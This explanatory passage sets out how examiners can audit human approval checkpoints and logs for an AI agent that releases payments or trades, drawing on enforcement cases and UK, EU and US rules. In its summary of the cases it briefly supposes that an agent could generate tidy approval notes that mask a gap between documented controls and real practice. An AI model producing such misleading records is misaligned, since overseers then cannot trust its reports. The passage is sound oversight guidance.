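To tell whether anyone maintained the checkpoint itself, the examiner needs evidence from the whole year, starting with a list of the firm's agents, because records of single payments can't show this. In its 2025 review of algorithmic trading, the FCA found that the better firms' inventories included each algorithm's objectives, owner, operator, venues and risk limits, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. Weaker firms kept sparse lists that didn't identify who was responsible or weren't updated after changes.

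| Evidence | What it should contain | What should worry an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Limit changes | Old and new values, who asked, who approved, why | A limit raised at 2 p.m. and lowered again at 4 p.m. |
| Approval triggers | How often each one held an action | A trigger that held nothing all year |
| Halt drills | Time for each stage, failures, date of the repeat | A report that the button worked and nothing more |
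| Reviewer tests | Planted errors caught and missed, good payments refused | A perfect score on the same ten errors every month |
| Incidents | Cause, loss, remedy, date of the remedy | The same cause twice |
| Senior sign-off | What the signer read, asked and decided | A signature older than the test results |

The second row comes from trading. In its briefing, ESMA expects firms to at least count how often each pre-trade control has blocked or held orders, and to use the figures when they reset the limits. The FCA's new guidance on errors in transaction reports is a usable model for handling incidents, even for payments. The FCA expects firms to sort and assess errors, analyse their causes, see the remedies through, and have a way to escalate errors internally.

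Changes to limits and settings deserve particular attention because they can undo the other controls. In January 2025 the SEC fined two companies in the Two Sigma investment group $90 million. Staff had known since at least 2019 that employees could alter the settings of live trading models without proper controls, but the firm didn't fix this for years. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, whose decision records could still have looked entirely normal.

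Senior managers should sign something specific. A yearly certificate or self-assessment is stronger evidence if the person signing it has also seen the results of the failed drill and the list of planted errors that were missed, and has decided what to do about them. Meeting minutes that record a director asking why the token took 41 minutes to expire are better evidence of oversight than a page of signatures.

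### From the bank statement back to the board

An examiner who picks payments from the insurer's own log cannot find any that are missing from it. She should start with the bank's list of outgoing payments and trace them back to the log.

1. Match every payment to a decision record. At 6,000 a day, a month of 21 working days has 126,000 payments, and a computer can compare the reference numbers for all of them.
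2. Choose a sample to examine by hand. It should include some payments picked at random, and others that look risky, such as those just below £250,000 or in the hour after a halt.
3. Recalculate the checks with the limits in force on that day, taken from the history of limit changes.
4. For a payment that someone approved, compare the reviewer's login with the staff rota and see which documents she opened.
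5. Find the mandate version in the record, and confirm that it covered the payment and that the treasurer signed it before the agent used it.
6. Find the board's delegation that gave the treasurer power to sign such a mandate.

The bank's list shows the builder's second payment of £166,667 leaving at 10:18:44. Record 10977 has the same amount and account. The first payment was also £166,667, so the total of £333,334 was over the limit and the hold was correct. Reviewer 3 was on shift, opened the repair contract and spent five minutes on it. The treasurer had signed version 7 of the mandate two days earlier, and the board had authorised her to set limits of up to £500,000. The examiner has traced the payment back to the board's authorisation without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself.

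She should then test in the other direction, starting from the payments that reviewers refused and checking that the bank never sent them. If the hospital received £260,000 at noon, somebody had a way around the refusal.

If a reviewer finds no faulty approvals or mandates in a random sample of 60 payments, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% of all payments had one, but not that none did.

Some findings suggest that a checkpoint exists only on paper:

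| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The approval is later than the bank's release time | Someone added the approval afterwards |
| A reviewer approved payments while on holiday | Colleagues share her login, or software uses it |
| Forty approvals have the same second | She selected them all and clicked once |
| The policy names an approver whose job no longer exists | Nobody has used the policy recently |
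| Every written reason is "OK" | The form requires a reason, but nobody reads it |

Each may have an innocent explanation. For example, two clocks may disagree by a few seconds, so the insurer should synchronise them. The examiner can resolve most doubts by opening one of the reviewer's payments with her and asking why she approved it. Even if she has forgotten that payment, she should be able to explain how she checks payments.

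### Supervision that existed on paper

Regulators have for years punished firms whose practices didn't match their written procedures. FINRA fined the brokerage firm Robinhood $57 million in June 2021, partly over how it approved customers for options trading. Robinhood's written procedures assigned these approvals to qualified supervisors, but software the firm called "option account approval bots" made the decisions with little human oversight. The bots approved some customers who were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience trading options. An examiner who had read only the procedures would have found a human checkpoint. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

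A limit can provide just as little protection. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 to settle SEC charges that it had set its trading controls too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or roughly 63 days' trading. Counting how often each control had blocked an order could have revealed the problem, since a limit that high would rarely have blocked any.

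In December 2021, JPMorgan's US brokerage arm admitted that its employees had discussed business in text messages and on WhatsApp, which the firm did not preserve, and it paid the SEC $125 million. The firm's policies forbade using these channels for business, but the offenders included senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce those policies. Discussions about approvals could easily go unpreserved in the same way. If Reviewer 3 texts the claims manager to ask whether the builder's invoice is genuine and then approves it, her reason for approving it will be recorded only on her phone. The insurer should let her ask that question on the approval screen.

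The certificate can also be defective. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC found that the chief executive's yearly certification did not certify that the firm's controls complied with the market access rule.

In all four cases, the firm's daily practice differed from the documented control. An AI agent makes this mismatch easier to create because it can produce any number of neat approval notes. It can also make the mismatch easier to detect, as long as the firm's other systems independently record the times and limits.

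### Getting the logs from an AI supplier

Most firms will rent their agent's model from an outside supplier, which holds some of the evidence. Suppliers commonly delete customers' prompts and outputs after a few weeks, and several provide only a summary of the model's reasoning. An examiner who arrives three months later may find that neither the firm nor the supplier has the prompts and outputs she needs.

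A firm remains responsible for trading algorithms it outsources. Under ESMA's briefing, contracts for these algorithms should give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires contracts for critical services to include inspection and audit rights.

The SEC has a stricter rule for records that brokers must keep. A company that holds these records must normally file an undertaking to let regulators examine them and to provide copies promptly. A cloud company may file a less demanding undertaking, but only if the broker can access its records without the company's help, including help with decryption. An AI supplier's ordinary chat history would be a bad place to keep such records.

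The simplest remedy is for the firm to route every request to the model, and every reply, through its own software and store both there. It then depends on the supplier for only a few things, which it should put in the contract:

- the exact model version in each reply, and notice before that version changes
- a promise to preserve its own logs as soon as the firm reports an incident
- a named contact and a deadline for answering a regulator's questions.

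A large bank can probably get these terms, but a small broker that buys access on standard terms may not. The broker then has to decide whether it can justify using the agent for payments or orders at all. It could still let the agent prepare them for employees to release, since its own systems would record what the employees released.

### Cost, privacy and how long to keep it

Storage is cheap for the insurer. If each decision record and its logs take 200 kilobytes, 1.5 million payments a year need about 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. With records of the same size, an agent that sends 50 orders a second for six and a half hours a day would produce almost 60 terabytes a year. A trading firm could keep a short record for each order and store full prompts only when the agent plans or changes its strategy.

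Keeping records accurate costs far more than storing them. The FCA (2026) estimates that transaction reporting costs the industry £493 million a year, and expects its changes to cut this to about £385 million. Part of the work is correcting old reports. Firms will normally have to correct reports going back three years instead of five, but they must still keep the underlying records for five years.

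The logs also contain personal information that the insurer should not share widely. A hospital's invoice may reveal a customer's illness, and the logs record how long Reviewer 5 spends on each payment. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks* cites advice to use only the data that a specific purpose requires. The decision record can therefore hold a reference to the invoice and its hash, while the invoice stays in the claims system, where fewer people can open it. The insurer can later use the hash to prove that the invoice is the one the agent read.

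A payment can be replayed only if its invoice is kept as long as its decision record. If the claims system deletes documents after three years and the treasurer keeps decision records for six, half of her records will refer to deleted invoices, and nobody will be able to replay those payments. With write-once storage, however, the insurer can't delete a customer's details when it no longer has a reason to hold them. The insurer should keep names and medical details out of that storage, and keep each payment's record, invoice and logs for the same length of time.
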